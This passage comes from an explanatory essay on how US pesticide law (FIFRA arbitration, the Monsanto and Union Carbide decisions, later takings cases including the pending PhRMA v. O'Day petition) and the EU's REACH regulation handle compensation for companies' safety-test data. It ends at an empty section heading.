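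Arbitrators have also begun to consider risk. Bergeson & Campbell's *Pesticide Data Compensation Under FIFRA* credits one of the firm's own partners with winning the first award to take account of a risk premium, and reports that the idea has since figured in other negotiations and arbitrations. Crowell & Moring's *2018 Data Compensation Workshop Program Agenda* (2018) lists risk premium and interest among the key issues in arbitration, along with how to divide costs and whether a study qualifies for payment. In PCB007 Magazine (2025), the lawyer Lynn Bergeson said the price of data comes from a "complicated calculus" of study costs, risk avoidance, interest and the time value of money. These sources suggest that cost is now the usual starting point and that most of the argument is about what to add to it. But a handful of cases and some lawyers' descriptions can't show what a typical firm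 pays, especially as most firms presumably settle.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the scheme

Thirteen large pesticide makers, including Stauffer, challenged the arbitration scheme in court. Article III of the US Constitution reserves federal judicial power for judges with life tenure and protected pay. The companies argued that Congress had given some of that power to private arbitrators and then prevented judges from correcting the arbitrators' mistakes. A federal district court agreed and blocked the whole system of data use and compensation. The US Supreme Court reversed in July 1985. All nine justices supported the result, though only five joined the main opinion.

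The majority first reasoned that a data submitter's claim to payment from a follow-on firm exists only because FIFRA created it. This distinguished the case from one three years earlier, in which the Court had stopped Congress from sending ordinary state-law contract claims to bankruptcy judges who lacked life tenure.

The majority also saw the payment as part of a public programme to keep dangerous pesticides off the market. Congress could have charged follow-on firms a fee for using the data and paid a subsidy to the firms that had produced them, without needing a judge for either step. FIFRA in effect combines the two and lets the firms work out the amount. A follow-on firm consents to arbitration by making its offer, so the scheme does not force arbitration on an unwilling defendant. Courts can still correct constitutional errors and set aside an award for fraud or misconduct, which the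 majority took to cover arbitrators who wilfully misread their mandate.

Justice Brennan, writing for three justices, reached the same result but thought the question "not free of doubt". Justice Stevens would have dismissed the case without deciding it. He pointed out that FIFRA lets EPA use a study once a follow-on firm has offered to pay, even if the firm never pays, so striking down the arbitration rules would not have stopped EPA from using the companies' data.

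The majority left open whether "compensation" was so vague that Congress had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to the arbitrators. The district court in PPG's case took up that question the next year and found no violation, partly because the arbitrators had no stake in the pesticide industry. That ruling, by a single trial judge, binds no other court.

The Supreme Court has since become stricter about who may decide legal disputes. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud, because the claim closely resembled common-law fraud and the defendant therefore had a right to a jury. *Jarkesy* did not overrule *Union Carbide*, and FIFRA arbitration is easier to defend because data compensation has no obvious common-law precursor, is not a penalty, and is paid by a firm that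 has agreed to arbitrate. But the 1985 majority asked mainly whether the scheme was a practical answer to a regulatory problem, while the *Jarkesy* majority looked to history and read the exceptions to judicial power narrowly. A firm challenging FIFRA arbitration today would have a better argument than Stauffer had, but it would probably still lose.

### Making the loser pay

*Union Carbide* also left open whether a data submitter could go to court to collect an award. Griffin raised that question when Cheminova asked a judge to confirm the malathion award. Griffin didn't dispute the amount, but argued that FIFRA's only remedy for non-payment was for EPA to cancel Griffin's registration.

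The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed in January 2002. It reasoned that Congress had called the arbitration "binding" and the result "final and conclusive", and that lawyers in 1978 understood those words to mean a court would enforce the award. Griffin had accepted those terms in six letters offering to pay, and could have avoided them by producing its own data.

The judge also thought cancellation was a poor remedy. It would have come more than three years after Griffin began selling malathion, and Cheminova would have received nothing for that period. Each refusal to pay would have brought EPA back into the disputes Congress had wanted it out of. For the same reason, the judge did not require Cheminova to petition EPA before coming to court.

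Bergeson & Campbell's *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award* describes a later case over a smaller sum. An industry group called the Non-Dietary Exposure Task Force negotiated a $500,000 settlement with Tagros, an Indian manufacturer, during arbitration, but Tagros then refused to sign it. The arbitrator issued an award, Tagros still didn't pay, and in June 2015 the same district court confirmed the award by default.

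### Can an applicant know the price in advance?

Follow-on firms must commit before they know what they will owe. Taft's *Think Before You Cite* points out that an applicant may not learn what the data submitter wants for a study until after citing it. Griffin began selling malathion in 1998 and did not find out what it owed until 2001. In the $6m example, the firm could owe from $0.6m to $11m, and a court would probably uphold either figure.

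A firm may also owe more compensation after it enters the market. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021), the compensation procedures apply both when a firm registers a new product and when EPA reviews an existing one. In the early 2000s Syngenta submitted 190 studies for EPA's review of atrazine, and Drexel could stay in the market only by offering to pay for them. Drexel paid Syngenta $1.5m and, after another arbitration, made three further payments.

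Applicants can use the selective method to cite fewer studies, though this usually lengthens EPA's review. Taft recommends first estimating the likely bill and comparing it with the product's expected profit. The selective method doesn't change the price of each study, which accounts for most of the uncertainty about the bill.

*FIFRA*, by Bergeson and Hutton, explains that a firm can also repeat some of the tests and cite the rest. A sensible firm would agree to pay no more for a study than it would cost to repeat it, including the cost of the delay. This ceiling is useful for short, cheap tests, but for a study that takes years it is too high to protect the firm much. It also limits what the data submitter can charge only while the follow-on firm can still choose to repeat the study. Once the firm has cited the study and started selling, the arbitrators don't have to keep the award below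 that ceiling.

Some firms avoid paying compensation by leaving the market. Albaugh had a contract to pay half of Drexel's data costs, and when Albaugh pulled out, Drexel sued it for half of the later payments too, arguing that Drexel's offers to pay Syngenta had been irrevocable from the start. Taft reports that the federal appeals court rejected this argument, partly because data submitters often don't pursue companies that give up their registrations. A failed entry can therefore cost less than a firm's formal obligations, but only if the data submitter chooses not to pursue payment.

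The best defence of the uncertainty is that it came with faster entry. EPA can register the product while the firms are still arguing, whereas under the 1972 Act disputes over trade secrets and payment held up registrations for years. Large firms such as PPG and Griffin, which was majority-owned by DuPont, could afford a long arbitration and a bill in the millions. But an award at the top of the range could ruin a small company, and an eighteen-month arbitration like Griffin's might cost it more than the studies are worth. A small company can get certainty by agreeing a price before it applies, but the data submitter has little reason to hurry at that stage, because every month of delay keeps a competitor out.

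## When is government use of a firm's safety data a taking of property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Pesticide makers argued that EPA took their property when it relied on their studies to register a rival's product, or released the studies to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that secret test data can be property, but held that whether EPA had taken it depended on what Congress had promised when the firm submitted the data. Only data submitted between 1972 and 1978 came with a promise that trade secrets would stay both confidential and off limits to rivals indefinitely.

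### Monsanto's claims

Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6m on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted under FIFRA. The trial court found that developing a promising pesticide typically cost $5m to $15m a year for several years, and that a company usually waited 14 to 22 years for any return. The average company screened 20,000 other chemicals for each active ingredient it brought to market. Monsanto kept its studies under tight security because they helped it develop further products and would have helped its competitors do the same.

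Monsanto sued to stop EPA from applying the 1978 amendments. It said that letting other firms cite its data and disclosing the data to the public were both takings without compensation. It also argued that the citation rules served a private purpose because they benefited competitors, and that compulsory arbitration denied it due process and gave judicial power to private arbitrators.

In 1983 a federal district court in Missouri sided with Monsanto. It held that the citation rules gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". It saw little use in publishing the data, because the public could already tell from EPA's approval of a product and its label that the product was safe. The court thought arbitration didn't solve the problem, because Congress had given arbitrators no guidance on what just compensation meant. It also thought that Monsanto could not sue the government for the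 money afterwards. It therefore permanently barred EPA from applying the provisions. This was one of the two rulings that nearly stopped pesticide registration. Other federal courts had already reached the opposite result in suits by Chevron, Mobay and Petrolite.

### Why secret data count as property

The Constitution protects property but doesn't define it, so the Supreme Court looked to the law of Missouri, which treated trade secrets as property. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, added that a trade secret also resembles other property because its owner can sell it or put it in a trust, and it passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. EPA had conceded that much of Monsanto's data contained or related to trade secrets.

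EPA objected that Justice Holmes, in a 1917 opinion, had called the word "property", as applied to trade secrets, an "unanalyzed expression". Blackmun replied that Holmes had only said that the case did not depend on whether trade secrets were property. EPA also argued that federal pesticide law overrode any property rights Missouri had created, leaving nothing to take. The Court said this argument "proves too much", because Congress could then escape the Fifth Amendment by overriding state property law.

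The property right lasts only as long as the data stay secret. A firm loses it by showing the data to people who have no duty to keep them confidential. A published study can therefore still be protected under FIFRA even though the Constitution does not protect it as a trade secret.

### How the submission date decided the case

Courts usually decide whether a regulation is a taking by weighing three factors: its economic impact, the character of the government's action, and how far it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations. Those expectations are what the owner could reasonably count on under the law in force when it invested. This is the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 Supreme Court case. In *Monsanto*, the Court thought the expectations were clear enough to settle the question without the other two factors. FIFRA's rules had changed twice, so the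 answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study.

| Date of submission | What the law then said about trade secrets in the data | Is later use or publication by EPA a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | FIFRA had no rule on health and safety data; a general criminal law punished unauthorised leaks | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA could not publish them, or use them for another applicant without consent | Possibly |
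| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could use them on the statute's terms and publish most health and safety data | No |

From October 1978 onwards, Monsanto submitted data knowing how long any exclusivity would last, when its right to compensation would end, and that EPA could publish most of the data at any time. (Blackmun wrote that the ten years of exclusivity run from submission, although the statute he quotes in a footnote counts them from first registration.) If Monsanto submitted a study anyway to get a registration, it could not complain when EPA acted as the law allowed.

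For data submitted before October 1972, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Court held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality, because the pesticide industry had long been a matter of public concern and there was a substantial chance that the government would decide to publish the data. The Act also didn't restrict how EPA used data internally. In 1972 the industry's trade association had told a Senate subcommittee that officials already used one firm's data to support another's registration, "as a matter of practice but without statutory authority".

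The years between were different because the 1972 Act explicitly guaranteed secrecy and exclusive use for data that Monsanto had labelled as trade secrets, provided EPA accepted the label. Breaking that promise would destroy the competitive edge that gave the secrets their value. It made no difference that Monsanto could still use the studies to refine its products or register them abroad.

Even then, to claim a taking, Monsanto had to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had labelled them as such when it submitted them, and that EPA's use or disclosure conflicted with the 1972 guarantee. If EPA let a competitor cite the data, Monsanto also had to show that the competitor's payment did not cover Monsanto's loss. The Court refused to extend the protected period back to January 1970, the starting date that Congress set in 1975, because Monsanto could not have relied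 on that amendment in 1970 or 1971.

The Court added in a footnote that if EPA publishes a study showing that a pesticide has harmful side effects, and sales fall, the lost profit is not a taking of a trade secret. The profit falls because customers value the product less, not because a competitor gained access to the secret. A firm can therefore claim for losing the advantage its data gave it over rivals, but not for the damage a bad result does to its product. I think this rule is right, because otherwise the government would owe the most for publishing the studies that the public most needs to see.

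### Public use and the claim for money

The government may take property only for a public use, even if it pays. Monsanto said that the citation rules failed this test because they mainly helped its competitors. The Court disagreed because Congress had wanted to avoid duplicate research, speed up registration and let more firms compete, which were public purposes even if particular companies gained the most. As for publishing the data, the Court said it was for Congress to decide how much the public should know. It added that disclosure lets outsiders check EPA's decisions and helps people judge risks peculiar to their own use of a product.

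The district court's injunction failed for a separate reason. The Fifth Amendment doesn't require the government to pay before it takes property, so a court should not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Tucker Act allows such suits against the United States, and FIFRA did not clearly rule them out. A data submitter had to go through FIFRA's negotiation and arbitration procedure before suing, because its loss, if any, depended on what the follow-on applicant would pay.

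Suppose Monsanto submitted a secret study in 1975, and in 1985 EPA let a competitor cite it, which cut the study's market value by $4m. If arbitrators awarded Monsanto $3m, it could sue the government for the remaining $1m, but it would have no claim if the award were $4m or more. If EPA published the study instead, Monsanto could sue for the whole loss straight away, because FIFRA provides no payment for publication.

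If Monsanto had submitted the same study in 1971, it would still have had a statutory right to compensation from the competitor, but it would have had to accept the $3m because it had no constitutional claim to the rest. For studies from the protected years, the Constitution guarantees compensation for the loss in market value, and the taxpayer would cover whatever the competitor's payment did not. That loss may be well above the share of testing costs that arbitrators have often used as their starting point.

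The Court did not rule on the challenge to the arbitration system because no arbitration over Monsanto's data had yet taken place. It took up part of that question a year later in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*. In Monsanto's case, it set aside the district court's judgment, so EPA could go back to applying the 1978 rules.

### Justice O'Connor's partial dissent

Justice O'Connor disagreed only about data submitted before October 1972. Justice White took no part, so the vote on that point was seven to one. She wanted to treat publication of the data separately from EPA's internal use of it to approve a competitor's product. Internal use weakens the submitter's position in the United States but not abroad, while publication can destroy its position in both markets. A firm that accepted the risk of internal use had therefore not necessarily accepted the risk of publication.

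O'Connor thought that publishing the older data would plainly be a taking. Until 1970 the government's policy had been to keep such data confidential, and the Trade Secrets Act imposed criminal penalties for disclosure. The 1972 Act penalized disclosure only if the official intended to defraud. She could not see why the 1972 Act created a reasonable expectation of secrecy when the Trade Secrets Act did not. Heavy regulation could not explain the difference either, since Congress had not deregulated pesticides in 1972. The majority seemed to assume that a promise counted only if it was near the pesticide provisions in the US Code, but Monsanto's lawyers presumably knew about the Trade Secrets Act too.

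Justice O'Connor would have sent the case back for more fact-finding on reliance. The district court had found that before October 1972 only two competitors' registrations rested on Monsanto's data, and that Monsanto hadn't known about either beforehand.

Her argument about publication is stronger than the majority's answer to it. The majority said that the Trade Secrets Act banned only *unauthorised* disclosure, so Congress could always authorise disclosure later. But Congress could also amend the 1972 Act, as it did in 1978. Her position on reliance is less convincing, because the industry's trade association had described the practice to the Senate.

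### What the decision leaves to Congress

*Monsanto* does not require the government to offer exclusivity for future data. The Court accepted the 1978 terms because firms knew them in advance and they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. It did not consider whether ten years of exclusivity was long enough. By that reasoning, Congress could presumably have offered new applicants five years, compensation alone, or nothing.

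Changing the terms for data that EPA already holds would be riskier. If Congress cut exclusivity from ten years to five for studies already submitted, firms whose studies were still secret could make the same argument that Monsanto made about data it submitted in the 1970s. A legislature can therefore set whatever terms it likes for future data, but it may have to compensate firms if it breaks a promise about data they have already submitted.

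The Court also did not find that exclusivity leads firms to test more. Monsanto argued that the 1978 rules would make it harder for new firms to enter the market, the opposite of what Congress intended. The Court told Monsanto to take such economic arguments to Congress. It asked only whether Congress could rationally have believed that the rules would achieve their purpose.

The closest thing to evidence on incentives in the opinion is a remark that Monsanto had continued to expand its research and submit data after 1978. This shows that the new terms didn't make Monsanto stop, but not how much testing it would have done with a longer period of exclusivity, or with none.

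### Is the reasoning circular?

If a firm's expectations depend on the statute, the government can apparently avoid ever paying for a taking by announcing it in advance. *Monsanto* only partly answers this objection, because the Court would not let Congress cancel a promise it had already made, but that limit does not protect a firm whose secrets the government has not yet asked for.

A federal appeals court faced that situation in a case about cigarettes. In 1996 Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to give it a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had tried and failed to copy each other's products by chemical analysis, and the state did not dispute that the lists would make copying much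 easier.

The companies won. In the lead opinion, Judge Torruella (2002), in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, wrote that passing the disclosure law could not by itself defeat the companies' expectations. He cited a later Supreme Court ruling that had warned against letting a state "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause". He looked instead at how the law had treated such secrets in general:

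- Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets.
- Texas collected similar lists but kept trade secrets confidential.
- The federal government received only a combined list that didn't identify brands.
- Food makers could write "flavoring" on a label without naming each ingredient.

Against that background, the companies could reasonably expect to keep their recipes secret.

This is a good answer to the circularity objection, but it is hard to reconcile with *Monsanto*, where knowing the terms of the new statute was enough to defeat the firm's claim. Torruella distinguished the cases by saying that Monsanto had already handed over its data, while the tobacco companies were resisting a future demand. That distinction seems weak, because a pesticide maker deciding in 1985 whether to submit a new study also faced a future demand and had no claim under *Monsanto*. What the firm gets in return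 for its data distinguishes the two cases better.

The ruling is also a weak precedent. According to Holland & Knight (2004), the three judges split three ways: the dissenting judge agreed with Torruella about the right test, but the judge who shared his conclusion did not. The court issued an injunction instead of leaving the companies to sue for money. Monsanto's injunction had failed because the company could seek compensation under the Tucker Act, but that Act covers claims against the United States, not against a state.

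### Can the government make secrets the price of a permit?

Monsanto objected that the government was making it give up a constitutional right in order to get a registration. The Supreme Court replied that Monsanto did not dispute the government's power to regulate pesticides, and that voluntarily submitting data in exchange for the economic advantages of registration could "hardly be called a taking". A company that valued keeping its data secret more than selling in the United States could sell only abroad.

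Taken literally, that argument would let a government demand almost anything from a company that wants to stay in business. Massachusetts made a version of it, calling the right to sell tobacco in the state a valuable benefit. The appeals court rejected the comparison with a pesticide registration because Massachusetts was only letting companies sell a legal product.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court limited the argument that businesses accept the government's terms by choosing to enter a market. A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. According to PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in a later case about drug prices, the government argued that growers had chosen to enter the raisin market and could plant other crops or sell their grapes for juice or wine. The Court refused to count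 the ordinary sale of a crop as a government benefit comparable to a permit to sell dangerous chemicals.

*Horne* leaves *Monsanto* intact for pesticides but makes *Monsanto* harder to extend to ordinary trade. The difference is reasonable. The government did not need the raisins to decide whether raisins were fit to sell, whereas EPA can't judge whether a pesticide is safe without seeing the data, so asking for the data is part of deciding whether to grant the permit.

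A pesticide maker could argue that EPA needs the data only to judge that company's own product, not to publish them or let a competitor rely on them. But *Monsanto* requires only that conditions on a permit be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and avoiding duplicate tests easily meets that standard. If the Supreme Court ever required a closer connection between the permit and its conditions, FIFRA would be most vulnerable to this argument.

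### The pending case on drug prices

The Court may soon return to these questions in *PhRMA v. O'Day*. PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies, is challenging a 2018 Oregon law that requires manufacturers to explain large price increases to a state agency. The agency must post the reports online, but it may withhold trade secrets unless it decides that the public interest requires disclosure. It has received thousands of claimed trade secrets and has never used the public-interest exception to publish one.

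PhRMA brought a facial challenge, so it had to show that publishing a trade secret under the exception would always be a taking. A district court agreed with PhRMA in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025).

The Ninth Circuit accepted that the trade secrets were property, but held that publishing them would not always upset reasonable expectations. Drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry, and several states already had price transparency laws. Oregon had also allowed trade secrets to be disclosed in the public interest since at least 1987. The court considered the Oregon law "materially indistinguishable" from the disclosure rules in *Monsanto*, and said that a company unwilling to risk its secrets could stop selling in Oregon.

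PhRMA argues that this reasoning leaves every company in a regulated industry without protection. It says Monsanto got a federal registration in exchange for its data, whereas Oregon gives drug makers nothing comparable. Leaving Oregon isn't realistic either, because the law covers any manufacturer whose drug is sold in the state, even one that sells only to national wholesalers. Such a company might have to stop dealing with those wholesalers altogether.

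Oregon replies that the ruling is much narrower. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) stresses that all three appeals judges rejected the takings claim, and that a company can still sue if the state publishes one of the company's secrets. It also argues that prescription drugs are closer to pesticides than to raisins, because drugs and pesticides are both chemicals that need official permission for sale.

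Oregon is right about what the court decided, because a court can reject the claim that every disclosure is a taking without holding that none is. But PhRMA has the better argument about the exchange. EPA uses safety data to decide whether to register a pesticide, while an explanation of a price increase has no bearing on whether a drug is fit to sell. Heavy regulation alone can't settle the question either, because pesticides were at least as heavily regulated in 1975 as in 1971, yet *Monsanto* protected expectations about secrets submitted in 1975.

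PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in February 2026. The AI company xAI, which has itself sued California over a disclosure law, filed a brief in support. The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that Oregon at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to. On 22 June the Court invited the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, to advise whether to take the case. In *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, Morgan (2026) writes that the Court does this for about a dozen petitions a year and cites an estimate that it later hears 70 to 75 percent of them. Morgan works for a legal advocacy group that supports PhRMA's position.

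By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Solicitor General had answered or that the Court had decided whether to hear the case. *Monsanto* therefore remains the Supreme Court's only ruling on what counts as a government taking of a trade secret. The petition also claims that Oregon is violating the companies' freedom of speech, so the Court could decide the case without ruling on the property question.

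A win for PhRMA on the property question would mainly threaten laws that make companies disclose secrets for publication without giving them a permit in return. It would probably not affect FIFRA's rules on reliance, because neither the Oregon case nor the Massachusetts case involves a regulator using one company's study to approve another's product, and *Horne* expressly distinguished permits for hazardous chemicals.

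## How does the EU's twelve-year rule for chemical data work?

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, gives firms that submit safety data a right to payment but no exclusivity. For twelve years after a firm files a summary of a safety study, later firms that need it to register the same substance must pay a share of the study's cost. After the twelve years, they can use the summary for free. The first firm has to share the study, and the later firms may not repeat tests on vertebrate animals.

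### Registration and animal tests

Since June 2008, companies have had to register with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) any substance they make in the EU, or import into it, in quantities of a tonne or more a year. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) sets out its rules for sharing studies. A firm files a dossier on the substance's hazards and can normally start production or import three weeks later unless ECHA objects. Unlike EPA, ECHA does not approve products at this stage.

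The data each firm needs depend on how much of the substance it makes or imports. Below ten tonnes a year, the health tests are mostly on cells and bacteria, plus a test for acute poisoning. From ten tonnes a firm also needs a 28-day toxicity study, and from 100 tonnes a 90-day study and a test for harm to unborn offspring. Above 1,000 tonnes it may need a cancer study. Firms with substances already on the market could register later if they signed up in advance. Their deadlines were 2010, 2013 and 2018, with the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances due first.

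The data-sharing rules are in Title III of REACH, officially *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). Article 25 allows tests on vertebrates "only as a last resort" and calls for measures to limit the duplication of other tests. The preamble also lists efficiency and lower costs as aims, and it justifies the twelve years of compensation as a way to respect data owners' property rights.

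These aims do not include encouraging firms to test more. REACH makes testing a condition of selling, and the payments spread the cost among the firms that benefit. This is close to Wagner's proposal that a duty to test should come first.

### How a later firm gets the studies

Under Article 26, a firm must send ECHA an inquiry before it registers. The inquiry identifies the firm and the substance, and lists the new tests the firm would otherwise have to run, with animal tests listed separately. The firm may not start new tests on vertebrates until it has ECHA's answer.

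If another company has already registered the substance, ECHA tells the inquiring firm how to contact that company, which studies ECHA holds, and which of those studies are more than twelve years old. Existing registrants can see who has inquired, so a firm that wants to hide its plans from competitors can negotiate through a representative. The companies then have to agree that they make the same substance, because different production processes can leave different impurities.

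Article 27 requires the later firm to ask for any animal study it needs. It may also ask for other studies, such as flammability tests, or run those itself. The data submitter must share any requested study that the later firm needs for its registration.

The ban on repeating animal tests makes compulsory sharing necessary. Under FIFRA, the option of repeating a study limits what a firm will pay for it. REACH removes that limit for animal studies. If data submitters could refuse to share, or charge what they liked, they could use the ban to keep competitors out of the market permanently.

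The duty to share applies only to companies that have registered the same substance or are trying to. A university, a manufacturer outside the EU, or a company that submitted its study under pesticide law can refuse to share, or negotiate any price. Companies also don't have to share tests on a similar substance unless an existing registrant has already used them in its dossier for the substance in question.

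Firms continue to share data after registration. If ECHA reviews a substance and demands another test, Article 53 gives the registrants ninety days to agree on who will run it. If they can't agree, ECHA chooses. The other firms contribute to the cost and can get a copy of the full report. FIFRA's data call-ins work in much the same way.

### The rules for older substances

Articles 28 to 30 set up a temporary system for substances already on the market. Companies signed up with ECHA, mostly between June and December 2008, and joined a forum with everyone else who planned to register the same substance. Before running a test, a company had to ask the forum whether anyone had a suitable study. If nobody did, one company ran the test for all of them.

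An owner had a month to prove what its study cost. If the companies couldn't agree on how to divide the cost, they split it equally. An owner that refused to share an animal study could not register the substance until it shared the study, while the other companies could register without it. If the owner refused to share a non-animal study, the others could proceed as if the study didn't exist. The owner faced penalties in both cases.

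These forums closed in June 2018, and the last exceptional uses of Article 30 ended in December 2019. Articles 26 and 27 now apply to both old and new substances.

### What a letter of access buys

Companies file summaries of their studies with ECHA and usually keep the full laboratory reports. For the most important studies they file a "robust study summary", which must be detailed enough for an expert to judge the study without reading the report.

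A firm that registers a chemical later files only the summary of a study, but according to reachonline.eu's *Article 10*, it must lawfully possess the full report or have permission to refer to it. The exceptions are summaries at least twelve years old and studies that ECHA has let the firm use after a dispute.

Firms usually get this permission by buying a letter of access. The letter may cover only REACH registration, in which case the firm can't use the study to sell the chemical in another country or to meet a different EU law. It also doesn't necessarily include a copy of the report. Some buyers receive little more than an electronic token that lets them join the existing registration. ECHA advises buyers to get at least the results they have paid for, or a copy of the summary, because each firm is liable for the information that others file on its behalf.

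ECHA publishes many of these summaries on its website. Copyright doesn't protect the facts in them, so a competitor could write its own summary of the same study, but it couldn't register with that summary unless it had rights to the full report. REACH, like FIFRA, can therefore make a study public without letting competitors rely on it for free.

REACH is stricter than FIFRA about studies by public bodies. A company may need permission from the agency or university that owns the study, even if the study is publicly available.

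### How firms divide the cost

Firms must set the price of sharing data in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way", and each pays only for the data it needs. An importer of five tonnes a year doesn't have to help pay for a 90-day study that REACH requires only at 100 tonnes a year or more. ECHA's guidance cites its Board of Appeal's 2019 decision in *REACH & Colours* as authority for this limit.

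These principles left a lot of room for argument, so the European Commission adopted more detailed rules in 2016. Implementing Regulation 2016/9 requires a data-sharing agreement to contain:

- a list of the studies, with the cost of each
- a list of administrative costs, with reasons for them
- a method of dividing the costs, including refunds when more firms join.

Later firms can see these details before they pay the data submitter anything, even a deposit. Registrants must record their costs every year and keep the records for at least twelve years after the latest study. Companies with older agreements could unanimously waive the cost lists and the refunds, but a firm that joins later doesn't have to accept the waiver.

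Suppose two companies split the cost of a €300,000 study and pay €150,000 each. When a third company joins, it pays an equal share of €100,000, and the first two get €50,000 back each. If 200 companies eventually need the study, each ends up paying €1,500.

The first company's bill keeps falling, but it never makes a profit on the study. ECHA says that income from data sharing should only cover costs, which rules out a royalty like the one in PPG's case. Companies can still disagree about what a study is worth. They may value it at either its original cost or the cost of repeating it today. ECHA allows a premium for risk only in limited circumstances and with a justification.

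If companies can't agree on how to split the cost of a study, the 2016 regulation requires equal shares. A company making 5,000 tonnes a year would pay the same for a 90-day study as one making 150 tonnes. Tricon resisted equal shares in the ethion arbitration, but REACH makes them less harsh on small firms because those making less than 100 tonnes a year don't normally need the study.

Firms may also have to pay administrative costs, including legal advice, meetings and software, even for studies that have become free. A data submitter can't charge for establishing that two firms make the same substance, or collect money in advance for tests that ECHA might demand later.

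A firm that already has its own study, or disagrees with the choice of studies in the joint dossier, can file some or all of its data separately. It must still belong to the same joint registration and share its own studies if other members ask.

### What ECHA can do when talks fail

Both sides must make "every effort" to agree. ECHA expects them to answer each other's questions, give reasons for their positions and look for alternatives when they get stuck. When ECHA decides a dispute, it must also consider whether each side followed the 2016 regulation. A later firm may therefore weaken its case if it calls a price too high without asking for a breakdown, as may a data submitter that refuses to provide one.

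The later firm can take the dispute to ECHA a month after it receives the existing registrants' details. ECHA then has a month to act. It can let the firm use the studies without the data submitter's consent, and can first ask for proof that the firm has paid a share of the cost. The data submitter can claim a proportionate share of the cost from the firm. If the data submitter provides the full study report, it can claim an equal share and enforce this in a national court. ECHA's decisions are open to appeal.

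Suppose a firm receives the contact details on 1 March 2027, and the data submitter asks for €80,000 but won't explain the figure. The firm could go to ECHA on 1 April and would have permission by 1 May if ECHA met its deadline. The two companies could still argue about the money in court after the firm registered.

Under REACH, as under FIFRA, a dispute over the price of data does not block a competitor from entering the market. The competitor can also predict its payment more easily than under FIFRA, because it can start from the documented cost of the studies and the number of firms sharing that cost.

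The data submitter can still delay a competitor briefly. Under Article 27(8), it can ask ECHA to add four months to the three-week wait after registration, and ECHA can't refuse. A firm that filed its dossier on 1 March 2027 could normally start on 22 March, but would have to wait until 22 July if the data submitter asked for the extension. If competition would cost the data submitter €6m a year, the delay is worth about €2m to it, which may be more than the later firm pays for the studies. According to ECHA, the data submitter can use this option when the two companies have agreed to share data less than twelve years old.

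### What becomes free after twelve years

Article 25(3) lets any manufacturer or importer use a study summary for registration once twelve years have passed since a firm submitted it. The twelve years are counted separately for each summary, so a single dossier can contain both studies that are free to use and studies that still require payment. The first three dates in the table are the registration deadlines for older substances. The period began earlier for firms that filed before their deadline.

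| Summary submitted | Free for registration from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 30 November 2022 | Free |
| 31 May 2013 | 31 May 2025 | Free |
| 31 May 2018 | 31 May 2030 | Payable |
| 1 June 2021 | 1 June 2033 | Payable |

A firm registering a high-volume chemical today may therefore get most of the original data for free but still have to pay for later additions. These might include a study that ECHA demanded after checking the dossier, or one that the existing registrants needed because their output had grown.

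The twelve years start when a company submits the study summary, however old the test is. In one of ECHA's examples, a company ran a test in 1985 and submitted the summary in 2010, so it could claim compensation until 2022. The right can't have encouraged tests done so long before REACH, and at most it encouraged owners to submit the results.

REACH also lengthened the protection for some data that authorities already held. Under an earlier directive on new chemicals, other firms could use a study after ten years. REACH extended this to twelve, so other firms had to pay to use a study submitted on 1 June 2001 until June 2013 instead of June 2011. The change benefited data submitters at the expense of firms waiting to use the data, which is the reverse of Monsanto's complaint.

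After twelve years, other firms can use a study's summary for free, but only to register substances under REACH. The study's owner keeps the rights to the full report, and other firms still need its permission to use the study for any other purpose, such as registration in another country. ECHA also lets firms use these summaries to register a different substance if they can show scientifically that the results apply to it.

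A free summary may also be of little use, because some old ones lack information that REACH now requires. The later firm is responsible for the quality of whatever it files, and ECHA recommends checking with the data submitter that the full report is available. A firm might reasonably pay for a recent study instead of relying on a free one that ECHA could reject.

### REACH and FIFRA compared

| | FIFRA | REACH |
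|---|---|---|
| Exclusive period | Ten years for data on a new active ingredient, or up to thirteen with minor uses | None, but the data submitter can delay a later firm by four months |
| Compensation period | Fifteen years | Twelve years |
| Start of the clock | First registration for exclusivity, submission of the study for compensation | Submission of the study summary |
| Who sets the price | The firms, or private arbitrators if they disagree | The firms, with equal shares if they can't agree on a method |
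| Limit on the price | None in the statute | A share of the cost |
| Repeating the tests | Allowed | Banned for tests on vertebrates |

The lack of exclusivity matters most for new products with a small market. In the earlier weedkiller example, fierce competition would leave the first firm with a loss even if its rival paid half the test costs. The first firm would therefore not test if it expected a rival to enter quickly. REACH could delay the rival by only four months, compared with ten years of exclusivity under FIFRA.

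Compensation was probably enough incentive to test chemicals that were already on sale. Their makers had existing sales to protect, and every competitor above the tonnage threshold needed to register too. FIFRA also grants compensation, but not exclusivity, for studies that keep existing products on the market.

### The common data platform

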